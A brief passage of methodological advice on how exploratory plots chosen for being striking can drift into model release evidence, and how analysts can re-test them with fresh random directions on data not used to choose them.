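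A striking plot from an exploratory session can end up on a slide and then in the file that supports a model's release. The analyst has usually chosen it because it was striking, and a caption can't undo that selection. Before anyone uses the plot to approve a model, the analyst should write down the claim it is meant to support and redraw it with new random directions, on data that played no part in choosing it.
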